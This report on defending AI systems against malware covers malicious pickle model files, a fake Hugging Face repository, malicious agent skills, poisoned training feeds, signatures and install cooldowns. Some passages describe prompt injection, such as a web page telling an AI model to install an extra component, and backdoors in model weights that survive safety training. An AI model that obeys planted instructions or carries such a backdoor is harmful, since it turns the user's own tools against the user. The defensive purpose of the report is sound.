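# Protecting AI systems against new malware: hardening, adaptation and recovery

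## How malware reaches AI systems

Malware is software made to harm a computer system or to use it against its owner. *Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2013), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines it as a program that someone covertly inserts into another program to destroy data or otherwise compromise the victim's data, applications or operating system. That definition predates computer systems that follow instructions in plain language. A language model may carry out instructions it finds in text, so for AI systems the term has to include malicious instructions as well as programs.

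AI systems are targets for malware because anyone who runs a model depends on files, code and data that strangers wrote. AI is also used for defence. Security firms train detectors, which are models that classify files or behaviour as malicious or benign. A detector also depends on files, code and training data, so an attacker can target it first. According to The Next Web's *The AI industry’s model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* (2026), attackers have already done this with an ordinary security tool, poisoning the open-source scanner Trivy and using it to breach the European Commission.

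A virus copies itself into other programs or files and often needs a person to open them, while a worm is a complete program that spreads by itself. Souppaya and Scarfone already thought in 2013 that many or most specimens mixed such types, and they advised organisations not to spend much time classifying them. Whether malware spreads without help still matters, because it determines how long defenders have to respond. A June 2026 bulletin on Mondaq describes Miasma, a worm that stole credentials from software developers and used them to spread malicious code through repositories that other people trusted. It also mentions worms that use AI to study each machine and devise an attack for it, though only as proofs of concept.

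Counts of malicious software packages are large and hard to interpret. Sonatype, which sells tools that block such packages, had logged 1,346,867 by the end of March 2026, only 21,764 of them in the first three months of the year (Sonatype, 2026). Its *Q2 2026 Open Source Malware Index* puts the total at 1.8 million by the end of June. The second quarter therefore added about 450,000, close to the 454,648 that Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 454,000+ Malicious Open Source Packages* gives for the whole of 2025. Bulk abuse of the registries probably explains most of that jump, since Sonatype names it as a theme of the quarter. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* gives steadier figures for npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages, with just over 6,500 malware advisories in the year to May 2026 and roughly 6,200 the year before.

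### What an AI system consists of

Most of the openings for malware in an AI system lie outside the model. An attacker gains something different from each part of the system.

| Part | What it is | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that training produces and that fix the model's behaviour | By altering them, a backdoor: hidden behaviour that a trigger known to the attacker sets off. By copying them, the model itself |
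| Code and dependencies | The program that runs the model, and the packages that program imports | The power to run commands on the machine, with the program's own rights |
| Training data | The examples from which the model learns | Influence over the mistakes of the next version |
| Prompts and memory | Standing instructions, documents the model reads, notes it keeps between sessions | Control over what the model does next, and over later sessions too if the planted text stays in memory |
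| Tools | Commands, files, mail accounts and services that the model can use | A way to turn planted text into action |
| Credentials | Keys, tokens and passwords | Access to other systems, which can outlast the malware |

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI, sorts attackers by what they can control: the training data, the queries sent to the model, the model's parameters, or the outside resources that the model reads while it works. Control of outside resources is often the easiest to get, because an attacker may only need to publish a web page that the model will eventually open.

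Credentials deserve more attention than their place at the bottom of the table suggests, because an attacker with a stolen key can come back as a legitimate user even after the victim deletes the malicious package. Of the malicious packages that Sonatype found in the first quarter of 2026, about 19% stole secrets, 22% sent out information about the machine, and another 16% prepared the machine for further malware.

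### One deployment, five ways in

Suppose a small firm sets up a coding agent in an ordinary way. An agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as by running commands, reading files or sending messages. The firm downloads an open model from a public repository, installs a public package to connect it to the company's code, and adds a skill that teaches the agent to deploy websites. The agent is also allowed to search the web. The firm runs a small malware detector on everything the agent downloads, and retrains it each month on a public feed of newly reported malware.

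Malware can enter as soon as the firm loads a model. Python's pickle, a common format for model files, stores instructions for rebuilding the model along with its weights. Those instructions can include any code, which runs when somebody loads the file. The weights themselves can also contain a backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors in a ready-made model survived both the user's further training and additional safety training. A scanner that searches files for hostile code would not find such a backdoor, because it is in the weights.

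Malware can also arrive in the package, because installing one can mean running its author's code at once. GitHub's *How we took malware advisories beyond npm* warns that a compromised package can steal credentials during installation. This is the standard form of a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through a component they trust. The firm picked this package itself, but the agent will later pick others, and there may be no person checking their names. Sonatype (2026), in its yearly report on the software supply chain, analysed some 37,000 upgrade recommendations and found that GPT-5, working without live package data, invented 27.8% of the component versions and in some cases suggested actual malware. This was a vendor's test of a 2025 model that was denied lookups, so the percentage is weak evidence about a current agent that can query a registry, but the agent's choices need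 checking whatever the exact rate.

A skill is a downloadable bundle of instructions and code that gives an agent a new ability. According to The Next Web, the agent selects a skill during a task, and the code then runs with the agent's permissions, so a malicious skill can work without anyone clicking on anything. If a firm gave the agent its cloud password so that it could deploy websites, the skill's author can reach that password too. The operator of an MCP server, a program that offers tools to an AI assistant through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol, has similar access.

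Attackers can reach an AI agent through prompt injection, which means placing text in material that a model reads so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. For example, a web page that explains how to use a library might include a line telling any AI assistant to install an extra component. Vassilev and colleagues trace the weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel. They compare it to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form reaches a database as a command. The risk is greater for agents because the result of each step goes back into the model, so one malicious sentence can steer a long series of actions. A scanner that examines files may have nothing to examine, since the attack consists of ordinary English. Files in a code repository can also carry injected instructions. In its summary of security incidents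 in the third quarter of 2026, SC Media notes that worms exploited the configuration files of coding assistants such as Claude Code and Cursor.

The last way in is through the monthly retraining. In a poisoning attack, someone plants data in a training set or threat feed so that the resulting model makes errors. Some publishers distribute datasets as lists of web addresses, and Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. To poison the firm's detector, an attacker would want malicious files to enter the feed labeled as harmless, or harmless files labeled as malicious, so that next month's version lets a certain program through or blocks software the firm needs. A malicious package acts within seconds, but a planted example has no effect until someone trains a model on it, and by then the feed may have changed. GitHub,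 which now imports a shared list of malicious packages, says it built the pipeline to be "paranoid".

An attack can also combine these five routes. The web page can lead to the package, the package to the credentials, and the credentials to the firm's own repository, from which the next victim downloads. It may therefore mean little to ask which route is the most dangerous, though OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, does rank the risks of applications built on language models. ReversingLabs reports that prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive information keep the top two places in the 2026 list. Excessive agency, which means giving a model more power to act than its task needs, rose from sixth to third, ahead of supply-chain risk in fourth and poisoning in fifth. Security experts drew on real incidents to compile the list, but its order is not a count of attacks.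 The rise of excessive agency fits the case above, where the harm from almost every route depends on what the firm let the agent access.

### Why new malware is hard to recognise

The oldest method of detection is the signature, a pattern that identifies a known piece of malware, such as a sequence of bytes or a file name. Signatures work well on the malware they describe, but they miss new malware until someone catches a sample, an analyst finds a pattern that harmless files do not share, and the vendor sends that pattern to every machine. Souppaya and Scarfone note that one antivirus vendor may have a signature ready several hours before another, and that attackers with cheap toolkits can make a different variant for each victim. Package registries have the same problem. Help Net Security's *Open-source malware zeroes in on developer environments* (2026) reports that in 2025 attackers published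 malicious packages in large batches and quickly replaced those that the registries removed. The packages in a batch shared naming patterns and internal code, which a broad signature could match.

A trained detector learns from many labelled examples which combinations of features go with malicious files and which with harmless ones, then scores each new file. Because it does not need an exact match, it can catch a variant that nobody has seen before. But the score is reliable only to the extent that the new file resembles the training examples, and that resemblance fades over time. This change in the data a model receives, which makes the model less accurate, is called drift. Harmless software drifts too. For example, a legitimate new deployment tool that reads passwords and contacts a remote server looks much like password-stealing malware. Attackers add to the drift on purpose by altering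 their programs until a detector lets them through.

Making the detector more sensitive also produces more false alarms. Even a low false-positive rate (the share of harmless items wrongly flagged) can generate more alerts than people can review. For example, a firm that checked 20,000 harmless packages a week at a false-positive rate of 1% would get 200 false alarms. If two malicious packages arrived in the same week and the detector caught both, fewer than one in a hundred alarms would be real. GitHub paused its malware alerts in 2022 because private packages that shared a name with malicious public ones set off too many false alarms. It did not announce a redesigned version until March 2026, in *Dependabot now detects malware in npm dependencies* (2026).

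An attack can also succeed without being technically new. Brian Fox of Sonatype said that the biggest attacks of early 2026 succeeded by abusing trusted names, tools and release processes, and that novelty had little to do with it. A detector that looks for unfamiliar software is poorly suited to catching a change of a few lines in a package the firm has used for years. A package's age doesn't prove it is safe either. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes a three-year campaign in which attackers had published eight malicious packages since August 2023. The download count doesn't show how many victims there were, because automated systems fetch many packages that nobody uses.

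### Changing too slowly and changing too readily

Log4Shell supports the advice to update ageing defences as fast as possible. It is a critical flaw in Log4j, a logging library for Java programs, and a well-known way for malware to enter systems. Fixed versions of Log4j have existed for more than four years, but Sonatype still counted 42 million downloads of vulnerable versions in 2025. The people who downloaded those versions could have removed the flaw at any time by switching to a fixed one.

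Installing updates too quickly can also let malware in. In September 2025 an attacker tricked one maintainer into giving up login details and published altered versions of chalk, debug and other npm packages, which together are downloaded more than 2 billion times a week. The altered versions were removed after about two hours, which is quick, but GitHub points out that this is ample time for an automated update tool to notice a new release and propose it. The teams that updated most promptly were at the greatest risk, and a team running a week behind would have avoided the altered versions entirely.

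Detection involves the same choice between acting quickly and checking first. Souppaya and Scarfone observe that an administrator who writes a signature for a network filter within minutes can block a new threat hours before antivirus vendors do. However, a badly written signature will also block legitimate traffic. Retraining a detector every day on a fresh feed would teach it to recognize new attacks sooner, but it would also add planted examples to the training data before anyone had time to check them.

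Delaying an update is dangerous when attackers are already exploiting the flaw it fixes, but usually not when the release is routine. Mondaq reports that in June 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA gave federal bodies three days to patch a flaw in Ivanti Sentry, a security gateway, when attackers had already compromised many gateways. Since July, GitHub's update tool Dependabot has by default held back ordinary new releases for at least three days, but GitHub lets security updates through immediately. Both rules rely on someone being able to tell a genuine fix from a release falsely labelled as one.

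## Checking models, packages and agent skills before they run

Telling a genuine release from a fake one takes several checks, and the safest order delays running anything for as long as possible. Before installing a model, package or skill, a user should confirm who published it, choose a file format that cannot contain code, and scan the files. The user should then compare hashes and signatures with those the publisher issued, and only after that open the files, on a machine with nothing worth stealing. Attackers or researchers have found ways past most of these checks, which is the main reason to do all of them.

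### Confirming the publisher

On 7 May 2026 the security firm HiddenLayer found malware in Open-OSS/privacy-filter, a repository on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing AI models. The name imitated Privacy Filter, a model OpenAI had released. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the repository's model card (the page that describes a model) was copied almost word for word from OpenAI's, including the link to OpenAI's PDF. The one difference in the instructions was that they told users to download the repository and run a file, start.bat on Windows or loader.py on Linux and macOS.

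The script loader.py began with decoy code that printed fake training output. It then called a function that turned off verification of secure connections, fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window. The function's name suggested that it checked the integrity of the files. Because the command was on another site, the attacker could change it without touching the repository. On Windows, the final payload was an infostealer, a program that collects saved passwords, session cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. On Linux and macOS, the command failed and the script hid the error.

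The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, which many people would have taken as a sign of safety. HiddenLayer judged these numbers almost certainly inflated and gives evidence for the likes. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 504 had names made of a first name, a last name and three digits, and 153 had names made of an adjective, a noun and four digits. Real people do use names like these, so a single account proves little, but it is hard to see how 98% of a genuine audience would fit one of these two patterns. HiddenLayer has no similar breakdown for the downloads, so nobody can work out the number of victims from them.

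Some of the same accounts followed a user called anthfu, who had uploaded six repositories containing a nearly identical loader on 24 April. The malware had therefore been on the site for about two weeks before anyone reported it.

Popularity is also a poor guide to whether an agent skill is safe. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites two examples. The security firm Mitiga saw automated accounts download malicious skills in bulk and leave positive reviews, and Cisco found that the most popular community skill on one major marketplace stole credentials while doing the job it advertised. Some of that skill's popularity may well have been real, since users have no reason to complain about a skill that works.

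A better check is to start from the publisher's website and follow its link to the repository. Following the link from OpenAI's site would not have led to Open-OSS. This check fails when an attacker takes over the real publisher's account or release process, so the other checks are still needed.

### Choosing a format that cannot contain code

Python rebuilds a model from a pickle file by carrying out the file's instructions one at a time. It keeps intermediate results on a stack, from which it takes the newest item first. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* identifies the dangerous instructions. GLOBAL and its variant STACK_GLOBAL import a named function and put it on the stack. REDUCE takes that function and its arguments off the stack, calls the function, and puts the result back.

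In a legitimate model file, the function assembles an array of weights from stored numbers. An attacker can instead name a function that runs system commands and supply the command as its argument. Python treats both calls the same way, so the command runs while the file is loading, before the program loading the model has anything to inspect. The import alone can be enough to run malicious code, because Python runs a module's top-level code the first time it imports it.

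Publishers can avoid the problem by using safetensors, a format that Hugging Face describes as a secure alternative to pickle and that the security firm Trail of Bits has audited. A safetensors file has a header giving the name, number type, shape and position of each array, followed by the numbers themselves. Unlike pickle, the format has no way to store arbitrary Python objects, import a module or call a function, so loading a file amounts to copying numbers into memory.

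Safetensors also leaves out the program that runs the model, which has to come from an installed library or from Python files in the same repository. Those files can contain any code. The malware in Open-OSS/privacy-filter started from a script, so a safe format for the weights would have made no difference. Five of the six anthfu repositories had GGUF in their names, another format that stores weights without Python code. No file format protects against a backdoor in the weights themselves.

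Many models are still available only as pickle files. PyTorch, one of the most widely used libraries for building models, saves and loads with pickle by default, according to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*. Since version 2.6, however, it has loaded files in a restricted mode, weights_only=True, unless the caller supplies their own pickle module. According to comments in the source code (PyTorch's *weights only unpickler*), the loader in this mode looks up each function or class named in a file on a fixed list, rather than searching Python for it. The list contains PyTorch's own data types, the functions that rebuild arrays and a few simple containers, and the loader rejects anything else. Users can add classes they consider safe, but each addition is more code that a malicious file could use.

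Restricted loading has failed twice. In April 2025, Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE) listed a PyTorch flaw that let an attacker run commands even when users had followed the standard advice and switched on the restricted mode. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) lists versions 2.5.1 and earlier as affected and 2.6.0 as fixed.

The next failure, in January 2026, had a different cause. According to OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, the restricted loader applied dictionary operations to objects that were not dictionaries and did not check that the amount of data in a file matched the amount declared. A crafted file could use these errors to corrupt the program's memory and possibly run code. A list of permitted functions does little to prevent this, because the attack does not need a forbidden function. Version 2.10.0 contains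 the fix.

Rule *B614* in Bandit, a tool that checks Python code for risky calls, lists weights_only=True and safetensors as safe alternatives to ordinary loading. Given this record, weights_only=True deserves less trust than safetensors. A team should use the safetensors version where the publisher offers one, and should require PyTorch 2.10.0 or later for any pickle it cannot avoid. Converting a pickle to safetensors requires loading it once, so the team should do the conversion on an isolated machine.

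### What scanners look for and what they miss

A scanner reads a model file without loading it. Picklescan, the open-source tool that Hugging Face uses, finds the functions that a pickle would import and compares them with a blocklist of dangerous ones. Python has many functions that can end up running code, and a blocklist contains only those that somebody has thought of. ReversingLabs cites researchers at Checkmarx who found functions that an attacker could use but that were missing from the list. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (September 2025) showed that the problem remained: the firm uploaded a malicious pickle to a test repository on Hugging Face, and it went undetected. The file could load a different model, chosen by the attacker, from the internet.

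Unusual packaging can also defeat a scanner. In early 2025 ReversingLabs reported two models on Hugging Face that Picklescan had not flagged, and named the technique nullifAI. The models contained ordinary malicious code that connected to a fixed address and gave whoever was at that address control of the machine. But PyTorch normally packs its pickle into a ZIP archive, and these models were compressed with 7z instead. ReversingLabs thinks this is probably why Picklescan missed them. PyTorch's usual loading function could not open the 7z files either, and ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like a trial of the method than a real campaign.

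The more instructive fault was an error inside the pickles, shortly after the malicious code. To test its effect, ReversingLabs built a harmless pickle that wrote a short text file when loaded. Picklescan correctly warned about it. The researchers then inserted one stray byte just before the end. Picklescan stopped with an error and did not report the dangerous function, because it checked that the whole file was valid before looking for danger. Python runs each instruction as it reads it, so loading the broken pickle still wrote the text file.

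Hugging Face removed the two models within 24 hours of the report and changed Picklescan so that it finds threats in broken files. The same gap could exist in any tool that reads a file differently from the program that will load it. Many pipelines block a file only when the scanner returns a warning, so a file that crashes the scanner gets through. Automated pipelines should therefore treat a scanner error as a failed check.

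Hugging Face now also shows scan results from outside firms. One of them, Protect AI, has a scanner that covers exploits in pickle, Keras (another library for building models) and other formats. The Next Web reports that Protect AI has examined more than four million models and found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of them (about 1.3%). The Next Web doesn't give a date for the count.

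The 51,700 flagged models are not necessarily malicious. A scanner can flag a file because it contains code, and Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*, a page about JFrog's scanner, notes that code inside model weights is not always malicious. ReversingLabs says the same about its own product's warnings, but argues that publishers should document such code and keep it separate from the saved model. JFrog counted far fewer models able to run arbitrary code, a little over 100, though in a separate, earlier search. A user who sees a warning can often avoid interpreting it by finding a safetensors version of the same model from the same publisher.

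### Skills that pass a review and change later

Scanners help less with agent skills because much of a skill consists of plain-language instructions. In early 2026 the security firm Koi audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub, the marketplace for an agent called OpenClaw. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) reports that 341 of them, about 12%, were malicious and attributes 335 of those to one campaign.

The skills in that campaign looked professional, but their documentation listed a "prerequisite" that the user had to install first. On Windows this was a program in a password-protected archive, which an antivirus scanner cannot inspect. On a Mac it was a command to paste into the terminal. The attackers made skills that people would search for, including 111 cryptocurrency tools, 57 YouTube utilities and 28 fake updaters.

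Two of the remaining six skills were harder to spot. They contained what looked like working code for searching a prediction market, but one hostile line, about 180 lines in, ran whenever someone searched. A reviewer who read only the installation steps would have missed it.

By 16 February Koi had found 824 malicious skills, but the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700, so the share had fallen below 8%. The newly found malicious skills included fake security scanners. Koi sells protection against this kind of software and benefits from reporting large numbers, though it published the names of the original 341 for others to check. Snyk, another security firm, classified roughly 20% of the skills it studied as malicious, according to The Next Web. The firms examined different collections and may define "malicious" differently, so neither percentage is a reliable rate for skills in general.

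A skill can also be clean when reviewed and deliver malware later. Li and colleagues describe skills that instruct the agent to download a script from a web address and run it. The attacker can keep harmless content at the address during the review and replace it afterwards. A script inside the skill carries the same risk if it names a package without fixing the version. SafeDep, a firm that studies software supply chains, demonstrated this with uv, a common Python tool that reads a script's list of dependencies and installs them when the script runs. If the attacker publishes a malicious version of one of those packages after the review, the next run installs code that no reviewer could have found because it did not yet exist.

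The agent is unlikely to notice malicious code in a skill's bundled script, because it normally runs the script and receives the output without reading the source. The user may not notice either, because approval applies to the skill's name rather than to a particular version. If the author, or someone who has stolen the author's account, changes the skill, the new version keeps the old approval.

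Li and colleagues cite a survey of 142,836 published skills in which 17,822, about one in eight, relied on instructions from outside sources that the survey classified as untrusted. Most of the developers of these skills probably meant no harm, but their users depend on whoever controls the outside source, now and in the future.

A reviewer therefore has to read the whole skill, including every address it contacts and every package it installs. The file's header needs to be checked as carefully as the body, because the agent loads the name and description of every installed skill at startup, even if it never uses the skill. The header may also list which tools the skill can use, but the standard does not require anyone to enforce the list. Claude Code applies it, but Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, does not.

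The team should then keep its own copy of the approved version, with all package versions fixed, and refuse skills that must fetch code or instructions from elsewhere. It also needs a record of where each skill is installed. In a campaign that Zenity Labs reported in July 2026, the hosting platforms removed the malicious entries within twelve hours, but this didn't remove the copies already on users' machines.

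### What hashes and signatures prove

A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, and changing even one byte produces a different fingerprint. If a team records the hash of each file it has reviewed and refuses to run anything that doesn't match, an altered skill or a new package version cannot replace the approved one unnoticed. This is a form of pinning, which means fixing a dependency to one exact version or file hash. The pins also have to cover the packages that each package installs, or an attacker can tamper with one of those instead.

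A matching hash shows only that two files are the same. If an attacker controls the web page that lists the hash, they can list the malicious file's hash instead, and the file will match.

A signature links a hash to its publisher. The publisher signs the hash with a private key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. With Sigstore, a free signing service, publishers don't have to guard a key for years. The publisher, or the automated system that builds its releases, proves its identity to Sigstore and receives a certificate that is valid for a few minutes. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has a project that uses this approach to sign AI models. Its tool hashes a model's files and signs the list of hashes, so verification fails if anyone alters a file.

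Users have to check whose signature it is, because anyone can sign under their own name. The person behind Open-OSS/privacy-filter could have validly signed that repository as Open-OSS. Users would need to check whether OpenAI signed it, which requires knowing in advance which identity OpenAI signs with.

Malware can carry a valid signature from the right publisher. On 11 May 2026 attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages belonging to TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. This took them six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). The attack was part of a campaign called Mini Shai-Hulud, whose worm spread to more than 170 packages, including some belonging to the AI company Mistral, according to SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026). SLSA is a public standard for recording how software was built.

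TanStack released its packages through an automated pipeline on GitHub that had permission to publish them. The attackers proposed a change to the project from outside, and a misconfigured test ran their code with the project's permissions. That code planted altered files in a cache, a store of components that the release pipeline reused. When the pipeline next ran, the planted files copied its temporary login token from memory and used it to publish. Tenable's *CVE-2026-45321* notes that the attackers never modified the publishing workflow, so inspecting it for unauthorised changes would have found nothing.

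The resulting signatures were genuine. The signed records that came with the packages correctly listed TanStack's repository, its workflow and the GitHub service that ran the build. Even a user who checked for exactly those names would have accepted the malware, and most users check less than that.

The SLSA project disputes several press reports that the packages met its Build Level 3. At Level 2, which npm's built-in records reach, a hosted service builds the package and signs a statement of where it came from. Level 3 also requires isolation, so that one build cannot affect another through a shared cache and the code being built cannot reach the signing credentials. TanStack's pipeline guaranteed neither. The project's argument holds up, despite its obvious interest in blaming the pipeline and not the standard, because Level 3 explicitly forbids the cache poisoning on which this attack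 depended. The project also admits that the misconfigured test falls outside the standard's scope, and that an attacker who fully controls the code inside a trusted build can still obtain a correct-looking record.

Publishers could also have caught the attack with an alert for packages released by a failed pipeline run. Both runs that released the malicious packages failed, and a failed run normally shouldn't release any. SLSA estimates that this alert would have detected the attack within minutes. Users could get packages from an independent party that rebuilds them from source on its own machines, because a poisoned cache at TanStack would not affect that build. Most small firms won't find a rebuilder for everything they use, so a cooldown, a deliberate wait before installing a new release, is easier for them to arrange.

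Signatures are still worth checking. They stop the more common and easier attack, in which a stranger publishes a package under a name confusingly similar to a real project's, because the stranger cannot produce a record from that project's repository.

### Opening the files in isolation

The last check is to load the model or run the skill on a separate physical or virtual machine with no passwords, keys or company data. The machine should have no network connection, or one that logs and blocks every attempt to use it. If the file is malicious, the attacker gains very little, and the team can erase the machine.

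Seeing nothing suspicious when a file runs in a test is weak evidence that the file is safe. The infostealer delivered through Open-OSS/privacy-filter checked for signs of a virtual machine or debugger, and for the small disks and low memory typical of test machines. The attack worked only on Windows, so someone who tried the repository on Linux would have seen only the decoy output. In a test without network access, the loader could not have fetched its command.

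For this reason the tester should pay more attention to what the file tries to do than to whether anything goes wrong. Loading a model whose weights are already on the disk should not require connecting to an unfamiliar address, starting a new process or reading the browser's password store, and a single attempt at any of these is reason enough to reject the file. Skills are harder to judge, because many need the network to work. The tester has to list beforehand which addresses and files the skill should need, then compare that list with what it used. The test should also run on the same operating system as the machines that will run the skill.

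## Choosing how long to wait before installing a new release

A new release may contain undiscovered malware, but waiting to install it may leave in place a flaw that attackers are already using. Datadog's *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) cites a February report in which half of the organisations had used at least one package within a day of its release. ReversingLabs quotes Vishal Agarwal, Averlo's technology chief, who sees an inherent conflict between patching fast and pinning versions tightly. He rejects any universal rule and would decide based on what each package can access and how much harm its compromise would do.

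### Pinning with a lock file

Most projects accept a range of versions of the packages they use. A JavaScript project that lists "^1.0.0" will accept later releases whose version numbers mark them as compatible, including releases not yet written when the developer set the range. Compatible only means that the release should not break the project, and an attacker who takes over a publisher's account can give a malicious release a compatible number.

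A lock file closes that gap. When the package manager chooses versions that fit the ranges, it records the exact version of every package in the lock file, including those that other packages depend on, and usually a hash of each file. Later installations can then follow this record. In npm, the command "npm ci" installs exactly what the lock file lists, while "npm install" may change the lock file. *Batten Down Your Packages* (Vanderlee and Carrera, 2026), Google's advice on supply-chain attacks, recommends npm ci. Li and colleagues think pinning and lock files would have stopped SafeDep's attack on agent skills with almost no effort from the skill's author.

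Pinning a package by version number alone is weaker than pinning it by hash. On PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, someone with a stolen publishing token could add a malicious file to an old release that many projects had pinned by number. Since July 2026, PyPI has rejected new files for releases more than 14 days old, according to Vanderlee and Carrera, but an attacker with a stolen token can still add files to newer releases.

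A lock file also protects a project only until a person or an AI agent updates it. GitGuardian's *Supply chain attacks every other morning* describes a coding agent that decided to update the lock file of a machine-learning experiment and so installed a malicious release of LiteLLM, a library for calling language models. The company's monitoring didn't cover the experiment, and an unusual load on the system revealed the malware. A firm that lets agents install packages therefore needs a waiting rule that covers them as well as its staff.

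### How a cooldown works

Registries record when each version was published. A package manager with a cooldown ignores every version younger than a set age and installs the newest one that is old enough. For example, if the limit is seven days and version 2.4 came out yesterday, the package manager will install 2.3.

The practice of waiting before installing a new release predates the current wave of attacks. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) traces it to 2019, when the update tool Renovate added a delay because npm lets publishers withdraw a release within 72 hours, and a withdrawal could break any project that had already adopted the release. Package managers added similar delays in 2025 and 2026 to keep out malware.

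These settings are easy to get wrong. *Minimum Release Age is an Underrated Supply Chain Defense*, a developer's blog post, notes that pnpm and Bun use the same name for the setting, but pnpm counts in minutes and Bun in seconds. A team that copied pnpm's value for seven days, 10,080, into Bun would get a wait of less than three hours. Vanderlee and Carrera warn that old versions of some package managers ignore the setting without reporting an error.

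Dependabot applies its cooldown at a different point, delaying the pull request it opens when a registry has a newer version. A pull request is a proposed change that a project can accept or refuse. The default delay is three days, but it does not apply to security updates, which fix publicly reported flaws. Projects can change the period or opt out, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*.

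Dependabot's waiting period does not stop a developer or an agent from installing the newest version directly. A team that wants the rule to cover everyone has to set it in the package manager too. The two settings can then conflict, because the package manager may block a fix that Dependabot has proposed. *Dependency cooldowns considered harmful* centers on this conflict, arguing that a flat cooldown obstructs the tools that deal with known flaws, which are more common than the problem it guards against. This is a strong objection to a cooldown with no exceptions. Dependabot now overrides the waiting periods in pnpm and Yarn for security fixes, but a team using another package manager should test its exception before an emergency.

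### How long malicious releases survive

Short waits work because people have found many malicious releases within hours. The altered versions of chalk and debug, which replaced cryptocurrency wallet addresses in any web application that loaded them, lasted about two hours. On 31 March 2026 attackers published malicious versions of axios, a library for sending web requests that has more than 100 million downloads a week. Vanderlee and Carrera attribute the attack to a North Korean group, which tricked the maintainer into giving up control of the account and then added a dependency that installed a remote-access program.

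The malicious axios versions were available for about three hours, although *Minimum Release Age is an Underrated Supply Chain Defense* says four. Even so, Google ended up helping affected customers in at least 15 industries and 13 countries. Datadog calculates that a 12-hour wait would have blocked both the axios attack and s1ngularity, another npm attack whose packages were live for around four hours. It considers 12 hours a bare minimum and recommends a week.

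GitHub chose a three-day wait to outlast most such attacks without delaying updates more than necessary. One of its reasons is the volume of malware, about 18 newly catalogued malicious npm packages a day. That count doesn't measure how long the packages took to find.

GitHub's other evidence is a review of 21 widely reported incidents between 2018 and 2026. The source appears to be *Minimum Release Age is an Underrated Supply Chain Defense*, which covers the same number of incidents over the same years. Its author says that it isn't a controlled study and that the incidents are the ones developers are most likely to have heard of.

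The post also tested a seven-day wait, which would have blocked 11 of the 21 attacks, shortened the exposure in two and made no difference in eight. Going by the exposure times in the post, only eight of the 11 clearly ended within three days, Dependabot's present default. The malicious package torchtriton, which affected PyTorch users in December 2022, stayed up for about five days, so that default would have let it through.

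The sample understates how well cooldowns work against malicious packages, because five of its incidents, including Log4Shell and the SolarWinds breach, did not involve a malicious package on a registry. A seven-day wait would have blocked 11 of the other 16. But the sample also overstates the benefit of cooldowns, because it cannot include malware that nobody has found and so makes malicious releases look shorter-lived than they are.

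Detection times from a large database are better evidence than a list of famous cases. Tassio (2026) combined detection dates in GitHub's advisory database with npm download numbers and recommended waiting eight days. Vanderlee and Carrera advise waiting at least 24 hours. The recommendations differ partly because each extra day of waiting avoids fewer malicious releases than the day before, and people can reasonably disagree about when the gain is too small to justify waiting longer.

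### Who finds the malware while everyone waits

Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* calls a cooldown a bet that someone else will discover the malware in time. If every user waited, fewer early victims would be around to notice the problem, and malicious releases might survive longer.

If everyone waited before installing new releases, how much longer malicious ones went undetected would depend on who usually finds them. GitHub expects maintainers, security researchers and automated scanners to use the waiting period, and all of them can find malware before it infects anyone. A scanner can read a package minutes after it appears. Most of this work could probably continue if everyone waited, but discoveries like the one GitGuardian describes, where nobody noticed the malware until it ran, would be delayed. GitHub doesn't say what share of malicious releases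 each group finds first, so the size of the effect is unclear.

Datadog expects patient attackers to adapt by delaying the harmful part of their code until the cooldown is over, and notes that code which does nothing at installation takes longer to discover. The delay also gives scanners more time to find the code before it steals anything, but an attacker willing to take that risk can defeat any practical cooldown. The person who planted a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool, spent two years gaining the project's trust, and the event-stream attack of 2018 lasted about two months. GitHub acknowledges that cooldowns do little against dormant backdoors, sabotage by a maintainer or a compromised build system.

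Sonatype's most basic objection is that a package's age doesn't show what the package contains, so even a 30-day-old release is not automatically safe. Sonatype has a commercial reason to play down a free alternative to its own tools, but the point is correct. It is a reason to inspect the release during the waiting period. A team that scans a release on the first day should scan it again at the end of the wait, because by then its scanner may have rules for malware that was unknown at the start.

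### What projects choose

Tanaka and colleagues studied how popular projects used Dependabot's cooldown while it was still optional. They started with the 10,000 most-starred GitHub repositories and kept the 1,462 that were active and had a working Dependabot configuration. Between July 2025 and the end of April 2026, 135 of these, or about 9%, adopted a cooldown.

A project can set a separate wait for each type of package it uses. The researchers found 244 settings with a general delay, ranging from 2 to 42 days, and 157 of them were exactly seven days. Few projects used finer controls, such as a longer wait for major versions, and some that started with them later removed them.

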